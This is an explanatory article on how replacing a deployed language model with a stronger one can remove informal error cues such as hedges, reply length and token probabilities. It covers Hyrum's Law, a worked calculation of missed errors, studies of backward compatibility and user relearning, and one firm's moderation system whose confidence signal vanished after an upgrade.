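# Losing informal warning signals when a deployed AI model is replaced by a stronger one

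## What informal warning signals are and how a model upgrade removes them

An informal warning signal is a feature of an AI model's output that people or programs use as a sign of error, though nobody designed or promised it as a warning. Examples include a hesitant "I think", an answer that runs on too long, a stock apology, or code that crashes. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software or sort documents. Providers are the companies that make and serve these models. Deployers are the organizations that build a product or workflow on a provider's model, such as hospitals, banks, forums and software firms. Hardly any deployer can check every output, so its monitors (the people or programs that review outputs for errors or harm) rely partly on informal warning signals to choose which outputs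 to check more closely.

Newer models generally make fewer mistakes, but they may also give fewer cues that an answer could be wrong, and the cues may not decline at the same rate as the mistakes. A monitor who has learned to distrust hesitant answers will see fewer of them after an upgrade, and may accept wrong answers that the old model would have hedged. An upgrade can therefore reduce the total number of errors while increasing the number of missed errors, which are wrong outputs that someone accepts because nothing prompted a check.

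### Designed and informal signals

Error codes are the plainest kind of designed signal. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since 2 September 2026 a deployer whose traffic rises too quickly can get error 429 with the code "slow_down", while a temporarily overloaded model returns error 503 with the code "server_is_overloaded". Each code has one documented meaning, so a program can act on it. Refusals can carry a designed signal too. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* check a response field for the value "refusal" before they read the text.

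Codes of this kind indicate that a request failed or that the model declined it, but not that an answer is wrong. A response with the wrong date for a treaty carries the same success code as one with the right date, so monitors rely on whatever else they can observe to detect wrong answers.

A paralegal who asks a model for a filing deadline looks the rule up if the reply is "probably 30 days", but puts the date in her calendar if the reply is just "30 days". She is relying on a hedge, which is wording that expresses doubt. Length can also be a warning. A support manager notices that his chatbot settles ordinary refund questions in two sentences and rambles when it has not found the policy, so he sends every reply above 200 words to a colleague. Programs can use a model's refusal wording. For example, a script searches replies for "I'm sorry, but I can't", counts those questions as unanswered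 and queues them for staff. Errors can also follow a recognizable pattern. An analyst finds that when her model writes bad code, the code usually calls a function that does not exist, and the program stops with an error message. She has come to treat a clean run as evidence that the code is right.

These four examples are invented, but the habits they describe are ordinary, and nobody guaranteed that the cues would last. A newer model may state the deadline without hedging whether or not it is right, write 150 words on every subject, decline by giving vague general advice, and produce bad code that runs to the end and prints the wrong total. The last case is a silent failure, which is a wrong result with no error message, crash or other visible sign.

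A fault can be noticeable only because it happens to leave a visible trace. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a fault that can occur when a developer switches off the model's "thinking", the reasoning it produces before an answer. Occasionally the model writes a tool call (an instruction to run a search, say) into its visible reply instead of sending it in the proper form. The turn completes normally, but the search never runs. Software that watches only for error codes misses the fault, while a person reading the reply sees a scrap of code and can tell that something went wrong. If a later version still skipped the search now and then but left out the scrap, that person would lose the only clue.

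### Hyrum's Law

Software engineers describe this kind of reliance with Hyrum's Law, named after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on migrations of very large code bases. Wright observed that once enough people use an application programming interface (API), the set of commands through which one program uses another, it no longer matters what the documentation promises. As quoted in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

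Hash tables are the standard example. Programmers use them to store items for quick lookup, and the documentation often includes a warning that the items may come out in any order. If the items happen to come out in the same order every time, people write code that works only in that order, despite the warning, and the code breaks when somebody improves the hash table. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) describes the same problem in the compiler project LLVM and adds other cases, such as the order in which a sorting routine leaves items that count as equal. Users also come to depend on an interface's usual speed, even when that speed isn't guaranteed.

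A language model has far more observable behaviour than a hash table, and providers guarantee very little of it. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI promises to avoid breaking changes, whenever reasonably possible, to its programming interface, client libraries and model families, but it warns developers to expect changes in how models behave from one version to the next. It also reserves the right to reorder the fields of a response or change the length of an identifier, which are details that Wright would expect somebody to rely on. The promises do not cover tone, length, hedges or apologies. Yet users see these things in every reply, and people pick up regularities in text without deciding to, as the paralegal did with "probably".

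Hyrum's Law is a rule of thumb from experience. It gives a reason to expect that somebody relies on a model's hedges, but it doesn't indicate how many people do or how much harm follows if the hedges disappear. The loss of hedges is also harder to notice than a comparable change in ordinary software. When hash order changes, code that depends on it tends to show a visible problem, such as a failed test or, in the LLVM cases, compiler output that varies from one build to the next. When a model stops hedging, nothing fails, and the monitor has less to check, which looks like an improvement.

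### What changes when a deployer changes model

Changing models can take little work. To move from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2, a developer edits the line of code that names the model, and Anthropic describes the rest of the move as mostly drop-in, with four changes that can break existing code. A model's name can refer to a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* presents snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version, so a deployer that relies on one can change model without doing anything. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that move to each new stable version automatically. OpenAI updated the model behind its alias "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, though it recommends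 other models for production use.

You can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which also has no date, is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic doesn't change a snapshot's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it can change the routing, safety filters and sampling around them, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and their results on visual tasks improved without a change of name.

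In *(why) is my prompt getting worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner described an earlier version of this problem. Providers often updated their models silently, and a case study of toxicity detection, the automatic spotting of abusive text, showed that such updates can make a deployer's results worse. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which is about moving an enterprise search product between models, compares a new model with a new schema, the layout of a database. Model changes are harder to predict than schema changes, which usually come with a clear definition and a version number.

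Providers also retire snapshots, which means they stop serving them. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail with a 404 error. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot dated 29 September 2025 was retired fourteen months later, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods that range from about two weeks for some preview models to six months for generally available ones. A deployer can therefore delay an upgrade but can seldom refuse it for good. The 404 error is at least a designed signal that is hard to miss, but under Databricks' *AI models maintenance policy*, some customers do not get it straight away. Databricks, which gives its customers access to other firms' models, planned to redirect calls for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026, so that calls that would have returned an error would get an answer from the newer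 model instead.

A new model usually writes differently from the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* lists both stronger task execution and a more concise, direct default style among the release's changes, and warns developers not to treat the model as a drop-in replacement. Later models have become less concise. GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed answers with lists and tables, and asks more clarifying questions, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than earlier Opus models and, Anthropic reports, more often narrates corrections to its own earlier statements. So an upgrade can add cues as well as remove them. But a fixed rule works about as badly when a cue shifts as when it vanishes. For example, the support manager's 200-word limit would flag almost nothing from a terse model and almost everything from a wordy one.

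Deployers can remove cues themselves when they adapt their prompts. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-6 Astra tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers "due to hypothetical risk". A sample prompt for Claude Opus 5 asks for short disclaimers and caveats. Both are sensible ways to reduce clutter, and neither is meant to suppress doubt about the answer itself, but a developer who pastes them in could still lose some useful hedges. An upgrade can also remove numerical cues. GPT-6 Astra does not supply log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the pieces of text it outputs, and OpenAI lists this among the points to consider before migrating.

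Accuracy and style tend to change together because of how providers train models. After a model learns to predict text, post-training shapes how it answers, often using people's ratings or comparisons of answers. This training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters typically judge an answer as a whole, including its facts, tone, length and firmness. If they like both correct answers and firm ones, training can strengthen both tendencies, and hedges may fade from wrong answers as well as right ones. On 10 February 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that changed both style and quality, with a more measured tone and clearer, more relevant answers to people who ask for advice. The two changed together in this update, but that does not show that ratings were the cause.

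Post-training can also alter calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. Good calibration alone does not make up for lost hedges, because a monitor needs a signal that appears more often on wrong outputs than on right ones. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a monitor find the wrong answers.

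### The arithmetic of missed errors

Two rates describe how well a signal separates wrong outputs from right ones. The hit rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that carry the signal. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of right outputs that carry it. Let e be the model's error rate, and suppose that a user checks every output with the signal, checks no others, and catches every error she checks. Then, as shares of all outputs:

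missed errors = e(1 − h)

checks = eh + (1 − e)f

Missed errors are wrong outputs without the signal. Checks are all outputs with the signal, whether right or wrong. In the following invented upgrade, the new model makes half as many errors as the old one but gives far fewer signals.

| Per 100 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 20% | 10% |
| Hit rate (h) | 70% | 20% |
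| False alarm rate (f) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs with the signal | 14 | 2 |
| Right outputs with the signal | 8 | 1.8 |
| Checks | 22 | 3.8 |
| Missed errors | 6 | 8 |

The old model gets 20 outputs wrong. Fourteen of them carry the signal, so the user checks those and misses the other six. The user also checks eight correct outputs, which makes 22 checks in total. The new model gets only 10 outputs wrong, but just two of those carry the signal, so the user misses eight errors, up from six.

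After the upgrade, an answer without a warning signal is slightly less reliable than before, even though the new model makes half as many errors overall. With the old model, 6 of the 78 outputs without the signal were wrong, or 7.7%. With the new one, 8 of about 96 are wrong, or 8.3%. The user doesn't check these outputs, so the upgrade looks like a success to her. She does about four checks where she used to do 22, and she finds two errors where she used to find 14.

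If she spent the time she saved on 18 extra random checks of outputs without the signal, she would find one or two more errors on average and still miss about 6.5, more than the six she missed with the old model. To get back to six, she would need about 24 extra checks, or 28 in all. The old signal reduced the number of checks she needed because it pointed her to outputs that were more likely to contain errors.

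Losing a signal is not always harmful. At an error rate of 10%, the hit rate in the example could fall from 70% to 40% before missed errors rose above six. If the signal vanished entirely, every error would be missed, but there would still be fewer missed errors than before if the new error rate was below 6%. A model that gave no signal and was wrong 5% of the time would leave five missed errors, one fewer than the old model, and require no checks. In general, a model without any signal leaves fewer missed errors than its predecessor if it cuts the error rate by a larger proportion than the old hit rate. It must cut errors by more than 70% to make up for a signal that caught 70% of them, but by only slightly more than 20% if the signal caught 20%.

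The result also depends on the assumption that the user catches every error in the outputs she checks, but real checkers miss some. If she catches only 80% of them, 8.8 errors per 100 outputs get past her with the old model and 8.4 with the new one, so the upgrade is slightly better. If she catches more than five in six, the old model is better. A careful checker therefore loses more than a careless one when the signal disappears, because the signal was helping her catch more errors.

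The same upgrade can therefore leave a deployer better or worse off, so the deployer has to measure the outcome. The usual tests do this only in part. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to compare models on accuracy, token consumption (roughly, how much text the model processes) and response time. Accuracy gives e but not h or f. To estimate those, the deployer has to check many outputs that carry no signal, which are the ones its monitors have been skipping. In the example, a sample of 100 such outputs from either model would contain about eight errors, far too few to tell the two models apart.

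## Experiments on users who learned an older model's weak spots

The earlier calculation of missed errors was based on the assumption that a user keeps the same checking rule after an upgrade. Researchers at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the University of Michigan tested what happens when paid volunteers keep the same rule. The volunteers had learned which cases an AI gets wrong, which is different from knowing how to recognize a hedge.

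*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) begins with a hypothetical doctor whose AI system predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital soon after discharge. She uses the predictions to decide who gets a place in a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some elderly patients.

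Suppose all five of the old system's errors per 100 patients were on younger people, and she checked those cases and caught every error. The new system makes two errors per 100, both on elderly patients, and she accepts both. Total errors fall from five to two, but the number she misses rises from zero to two.

### The box-sorting game

To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which a participant and an AI assistant named Marvin decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. Participants could see an object's shape, colour and size but not its contents. The game assigned the true labels at random, so nobody had relevant expertise or could learn to judge the objects unaided, and participants could only learn to recognise when Marvin was wrong.

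For each object, a participant either accepted Marvin's label or pressed a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted everything would break even on average, and so would one who computed everything. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as always mislabeling blue squares. To make money, players had to work out where Marvin failed from the feedback they got after each object.

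The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- For one group, the rule describing his errors stayed the same.
- For the "compatible" group, the errors shrank to part of the old region, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares. A player who went on distrusting every blue square would lose some easy 4-cent rewards but accept no new mistakes.
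- For the "incompatible" group, Marvin began to err on objects that the old version had labelled correctly.

The compatible update raised the score. The incompatible one left players worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule. Their performance dropped after the switch and later levelled out again.

The payoffs help explain the result. A player who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the 75 objects after the switch, the better Marvin therefore earns her an extra 15 cents, but accepting a single wrong label costs her 16. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. If a wrong label had cost only 4 cents, she could have accepted three and still come out ahead. The experiment shows that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse, but how often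 this happens elsewhere depends on how serious a mistake is.

### The compatibility score and the training penalty

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old model's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (items both models get right) / (items the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means that the new model gets nothing wrong that the old one got right. The score weighs all such errors equally, so it can be high even when an update leaves a user worse off. The doctor's new system makes only two errors per 100 patients, so it keeps at least 93 of the old system's 95 right answers and scores at least 98%, but she is worse off because both errors fall where she doesn't check. The paper also defines a stricter test for a single user, which requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. A developer with thousands of users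 can hardly track what each one trusts, so the overall score is the practical substitute.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that ordinary training does little to protect compatibility. They tested three prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will default. For each task, they trained one classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000. The successor ranked cases better every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, whose successor got 60% of the old model's right answers wrong. These scores probably exaggerate the disruption in a typical upgrade, because few real updates bring 25 times as much data and a classifier trained on 200 examples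 gets many answers right by luck.

The remedy is an extra penalty during training. A classifier of this kind learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λD

L is the usual loss on an example. D equals L if the old model got that example right and zero if it didn't. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. With λ = 2, a mistake on an example that the old model got right counts three times as much as any other mistake. For instance, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.6 on an example the old model got wrong and about 4.8 on one it got right.

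On all three tasks, the first gains in compatibility came with almost no loss in predictive performance. Performance fell more noticeably as the penalty pushed the compatibility score towards its upper end. Two other versions of the penalty, which trained the new classifier to match the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old classifier was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable. A developer can therefore usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more.

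### MUSCLE and negative flips in language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (2024). They counted negative flips, items that the old model got right and the new model got wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that are negative flips, whereas the compatibility score is calculated only over items the old model got right.

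The MUSCLE experiments used small open models from 2023 and fitted each one to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. When a new base model arrives, the adapter has to be trained again. MUSCLE then trains the new model's adapter further, working through the training text one piece at a time. The training pulls the adapter towards the new model's predictions where it predicts the next piece correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't. Only the new model has to run afterwards.

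The table gives some results for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages of test items.

| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 79.5 | 6.1 |
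| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72.2 | 71.5 | 10.5 | 78.1 | 6.4 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8 | 78.0 | 3.1 | 77.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 36.7 | 7.6 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.4 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, accuracy moved by 0.2 points, so anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed that Llama 2 got about one in seven of Llama 1's right answers wrong. MUSCLE cut those flips by 40% and also raised accuracy, perhaps because the adapter combined what the two models had learned separately.

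It had much less effect when the new model was far better than the old one. On the Phi 1 update, it lowered accuracy by three points and barely changed the flip rate. The 2% flip rate in that row is also less reassuring than it looks, because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems and its successor failed on more than half of those.

Summaries of conversations are seldom simply right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues measured how much each model's wording overlapped with a reference summary. Llama 2 scored lower than Llama 1 on 49% of the conversations, even though its average was slightly higher. Small changes in wording affect this score, so many of those drops would not matter to a reader.

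They also count items that both models get wrong with different answers, because users may have learned to cope with a model's usual mistakes. MUSCLE reduced these changes for the Llama and Vicuna updates. But the measure records only which wrong option a model picks, so it wouldn't detect the loss of an informal warning signal, such as a model picking the same wrong option but dropping the "probably" in front of it. MUSCLE also requires access to the models' weights, so a deployer that rents a commercial model can count negative flips but usually can't use this training method to reduce them.

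### Weak spots compared with warning signals

In the box game, the cue was part of the input, so users could still see that a square was blue after the update, and only its connection with Marvin's errors had changed. An upgrade can remove a hedge altogether, because the hedge is part of the model's output.

Compatibility scores therefore can't detect the loss of a signal. Suppose the new model's 10 errors in the earlier example were all among the old model's 20. The update would cause no negative flips and its compatibility score would be 100%, yet missed errors would still rise from six to eight. A developer could pass every test that Bansal and colleagues propose and still leave monitors worse off.

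Marvin's errors also followed a rule unusually closely. *Beyond Accuracy*, a companion study by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), tested errors that followed it less closely. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of players who made the right choice rose over time towards 100%. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the objects outside the rule, the share stayed close to 50%. Informal warning signals are more like the second case. In the earlier example, 64% of the old model's outputs with the signal were wrong, but so were 8% of those without it.

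This weakens the comparison, because a monitor who never learned to use hedges loses nothing when they disappear. But this objection applies mainly to people who have to discover a pattern by trial and error. People don't need 75 rounds of feedback to become suspicious of "I think", and a script that searches for a refusal phrase works without any feedback.

The most transferable finding is that people kept using a rule after it had stopped working, and incurred losses until feedback corrected them. The size of those losses doesn't generalize, because the game and its payoffs were artificial.

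### Whether users notice an update

People who change models seem to change how they write to them. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot conversations by 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, and found that phrasing settled into habits within three to five sessions. The logs included 246 people who tried GPT-4 after using GPT-3.5. These users phrased requests in nearly the same way throughout their last few GPT-3.5 sessions, but the phrasing of their first GPT-4 requests differed from that by about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another.

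Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. However, they compared the last GPT-3.5 requests with the first GPT-4 requests, and someone who switched straight from one fixed phrasing to another would produce the same result without exploring. The users had also chosen GPT-4 and knew they were using it, unlike a monitor whose provider has pointed an alias at a new version. And the logs show how people ask, which is little evidence of whether they check the answers differently.

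Users do notice large releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users saw new models as changes to reliability, trust and continuity as well as technical upgrades, and that reactions varied widely between providers. It also recommends keeping established models available during a transition.

Noticing a change is easier than judging whether it helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes an experiment in which 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The agent was updated after each round of corrections, and participants, who had been warned that an update could make it worse, chose between the old and new versions. When the update was harmful overall, participants who compared the versions on the board they had just been correcting picked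 the better one only 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. Those who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed most were right 72.7% of the time. A deployer who tries a new model on a few familiar prompts is in much the same position as the first group.

### How fast users can relearn

The harm may be temporary, because people adapt. The players in the box game did recover, and other experiments suggest that adaptation can be quick. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. People given DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people given the older DALL-E 2, and about half of that advantage came from changes in how they wrote their prompts, although nobody knew which model they had. But each person used only one model,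 so the experiment didn't test how people adjust to an upgrade. The target was also on the screen beside each attempt, which made failures easy to see.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the closest evidence on signs in a model's output. Its 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle, along with the AI's stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They couldn't tell from the puzzle itself, so they had to learn what the confidence figure meant. Over 50 trials with an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. With an AI that was more confident when it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group never really learned the pattern.

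A busy monitor could get through fifty trials in a morning. The overconfident AI resembles an upgrade that makes a model sound surer of all its answers, and people coped well with it. But its confidence still predicted its errors very well. In every version of the experiment, someone who knew the pattern could have judged about 97% of the answers correctly. If a new model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, its tone has no new pattern for anyone to learn.

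People may also be slower to revise their general opinion of an AI than these results imply. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI's answer was right and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials the estimate didn't change. Some of this is reasonable. Someone who puts the AI's accuracy at 80%, and gives that view the weight of ten earlier trials, should raise their estimate only to about 82% after a right answer, a change that rounding would hide. They should lower it to about 73% after a wrong answer, which is harder to overlook. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing.

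The more serious difficulty is feedback. In the box game, the confidence experiment and the trials that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, people found out at once whether the AI had been right. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or never, as it often does for missed errors. A monitor who checks only the outputs that carry a warning signal gets no feedback on the others unless a customer complains or a patient comes back. To relearn, she would also have to check some outputs that looked fine.

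Users might adjust faster if they were told how the new model fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants who received descriptions of how an AI behaved learned more quickly when to override it, and in two tasks they were more accurate from the start. The paper suggests issuing new descriptions with each update. Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical, because updates can be frequent and the changes often can't be summarized in terms a person can use. If the new model's errors no longer come with a warning signal, someone would also have to find those errors before describing them to users.

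## A content moderation system that lost its confidence signal

A person who gets feedback can eventually relearn when to distrust a new model, but a program's rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it. *Alignment is not free* (2025), by mlin4589, a Hacker News user writing for the company Variance, describes an upgrade that removed the signal such a rule depended on.

Variance used GPT-4o to moderate content by checking whether it broke a policy. Sometimes the model answered "true" and invented the violation, and Variance used the model's probability for the word "true" to spot these inventions. After Variance moved to GPT-4.1-mini, every answer in its test set came back at full confidence.

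### Token probabilities as an error signal

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every option, and the software picks one. Some providers show developers the probabilities of the chosen token and a few runners-up, usually as natural logarithms, or log probs. A log prob of 0 means 100%, −0.105 means 90% and −0.69 means 50%. The log probs of all the tokens in an answer add up to the log prob of the whole answer.

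OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) demonstrates this with a model that sorts headlines into four categories. The model gave a headline about a new smartphone a 100% probability of being "Technology". It gave one about a tennis champion who plays in an orchestra 97.23% for "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports", the second most likely label. A program can act on even this small gap between the top scores, and OpenAI suggests accepting labels above some threshold and sending the rest for manual review. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives similar advice, with 90% as an example threshold, and also suggests flagging answers where the top two options are close. In a code sample from Together AI, which hosts models for developers, any label below 85% is a candidate for a retry on a larger model.

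A true-or-false question suits this method because the whole verdict fits in one token. Suppose a moderation system has a threshold of 99%. A "true" at 99.9% counts as a violation, and a "true" at 93% goes to a human reviewer or gets suppressed. Suppression saves the reviewer's time, but it discards any real violation the model was unsure about.

The probability measures how strongly the model favours a token, not whether the answer is correct. In one of its own examples, OpenAI gave a model an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article contained enough information to answer certain questions fully. For two questions that the article covered only in part, the model correctly answered "false" at 99.14% and wrongly answered "true" at 99.59%.

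Token probabilities are an unusual informal warning signal because providers design them and recommend using them. But providers don't promise that the probabilities will track errors, or that the API will always return them. In the forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, OpenAI explained that the field is "optional by design" and may be empty even when a developer has asked for it. Together AI says developers should not use log probs to compare models. A threshold that Variance had tuned on GPT-4o therefore had no guaranteed meaning on GPT-4.1-mini.

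### What Variance lost, and why

The new model returned a valid confidence score with every answer, so nothing crashed to reveal the loss. But no threshold could separate one answer from another, and every answer passed at both 99% and 99.99%.

It is hard to work out how much harm losing the signal did, because the test set consisted of false positives, meaning content that a model had wrongly flagged. The signal's hit rate on this content fell to zero with the new model. Its false alarm rate can't be measured without correctly flagged content, and the set contains none. The set also doesn't show how often the new model invents violations in ordinary traffic. If GPT-4.1-mini invented far fewer of them, Variance could have been better off even without the signal.

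Variance guesses that distillation flattened the probabilities. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model may learn the larger one's answers but not its uncertainty. The post also connects the loss of the signal to alignment, the part of post-training that fits a model's behaviour to what its makers want. When readers on Hacker News asked about this, mlin4589 called it "more of a hunch than anything" and wondered whether others could reproduce the effect.

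One reader objected that OpenAI's earlier models had gone through alignment training too. GPT-4o had plenty of post-training and still gave Variance a usable signal, so the mere presence of post-training can't explain the difference between the two models, though a different kind or amount of it could. Size may also explain it. GPT-4.1-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, so Variance changed generation and size at the same time. Running the same test set through the full-size GPT-4.1 would have helped to separate the two effects.

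### Three failed repairs and a replacement

Variance looked for the missing signal elsewhere in the model's output, starting with differences in entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For a verdict with probability p on "true" and the rest on "false":

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.33 when p is 90%, 0.13 when p is 97%, and zero when p is 100%. Once every verdict has full confidence, the entropy is always zero, so the formula adds no information to the confidence scores. Entropy in the rest of the output can still vary, but it reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the facts.

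Variance also tried span consistency, which checks whether the model cites the same passage, or span, of the content each time to support its verdict. The idea is that the model should keep citing the same words for a real violation but different words for an invented one. However, a model can cite the same harmless passage every time.

The last attempt used perplexity, which summarizes the probabilities of a whole text:

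perplexity = exp(−average log prob per token)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and higher values mean more uncertainty. OpenAI recommends perplexity as a rough guide to confidence but says it doesn't guarantee accuracy. It also depends on phrasing, which can have little to do with the facts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model asked for the blue heart emoji and its name replied correctly, but the probability of the complete reply was only 72%. This was partly because the model could easily have used different wording or punctuation in place of tokens such as the opening "Here" (95%) and the colon before the emoji (89%). An invented violation in stock moderation language can have a lower perplexity than a true answer in unusual phrasing.

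Variance eventually stopped trying to read the model's confidence. Its system now makes the model quote the evidence and cite the policy, and filters the outputs. A program can check these designed signals by confirming that the quoted words occur in the post and that the cited rule exists. The checks can still miss errors, such as when the model quotes a real sentence but misreads it as a threat.

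Variance reports higher precision after these changes, meaning that a larger share of the content it flagged really broke a policy. This is one firm's figure for its own product, and it doesn't separate the effect of the workarounds from that of the new model. Precision also leaves out violations that the system fails to flag, so a strict filter can raise precision while discarding some real violations. The upgrade removed an easily obtained signal, but the replacement the firm had to build may be better, so the case doesn't clearly show that the upgrade made moderation worse.

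### When the number stops arriving

The replacement also works on models that return no token probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra. Other deployers lost these probabilities in earlier upgrades. One developer had used them to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, but had to stop requesting them after moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini (*Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*). A Google customer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

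These losses are often easier to notice than the one at Variance. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, another Google customer found that code that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash the day before now produced an error. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message stating that reasoning models don't support log probs. But one user did get log probs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in tests, although requesting two or more alternative tokens from the last two caused a server error.

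*GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer's post, reports that those models returned log probs for classification labels until the developer switched on structured outputs, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format. The models then returned an empty list. This is more dangerous than an error because a program that looks for low values in an empty list finds none and, unless its programmer planned for this, treats every label as safe.

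Reasoning models would pose a problem even if providers returned the probability of the answer. Once a model has written out an argument that the content is a violation, it is almost certain to answer "true", so the probability of that word is probably a poor indicator of whether the argument was sound.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Variance's suspicion about alignment comes from a passage in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probability it gave each option, A to D, with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before post-training but much less well afterwards, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". On multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after post-training.

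Later measurements confirm the pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after post-training. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. They also ran a test close to Variance's method. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "true". The table gives their MMLU results in per cent, with post-trained models in their normal chat format.

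| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, answer letters | Calibration error, "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 | 19.1 → 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 | 2.7 → 11.3 |
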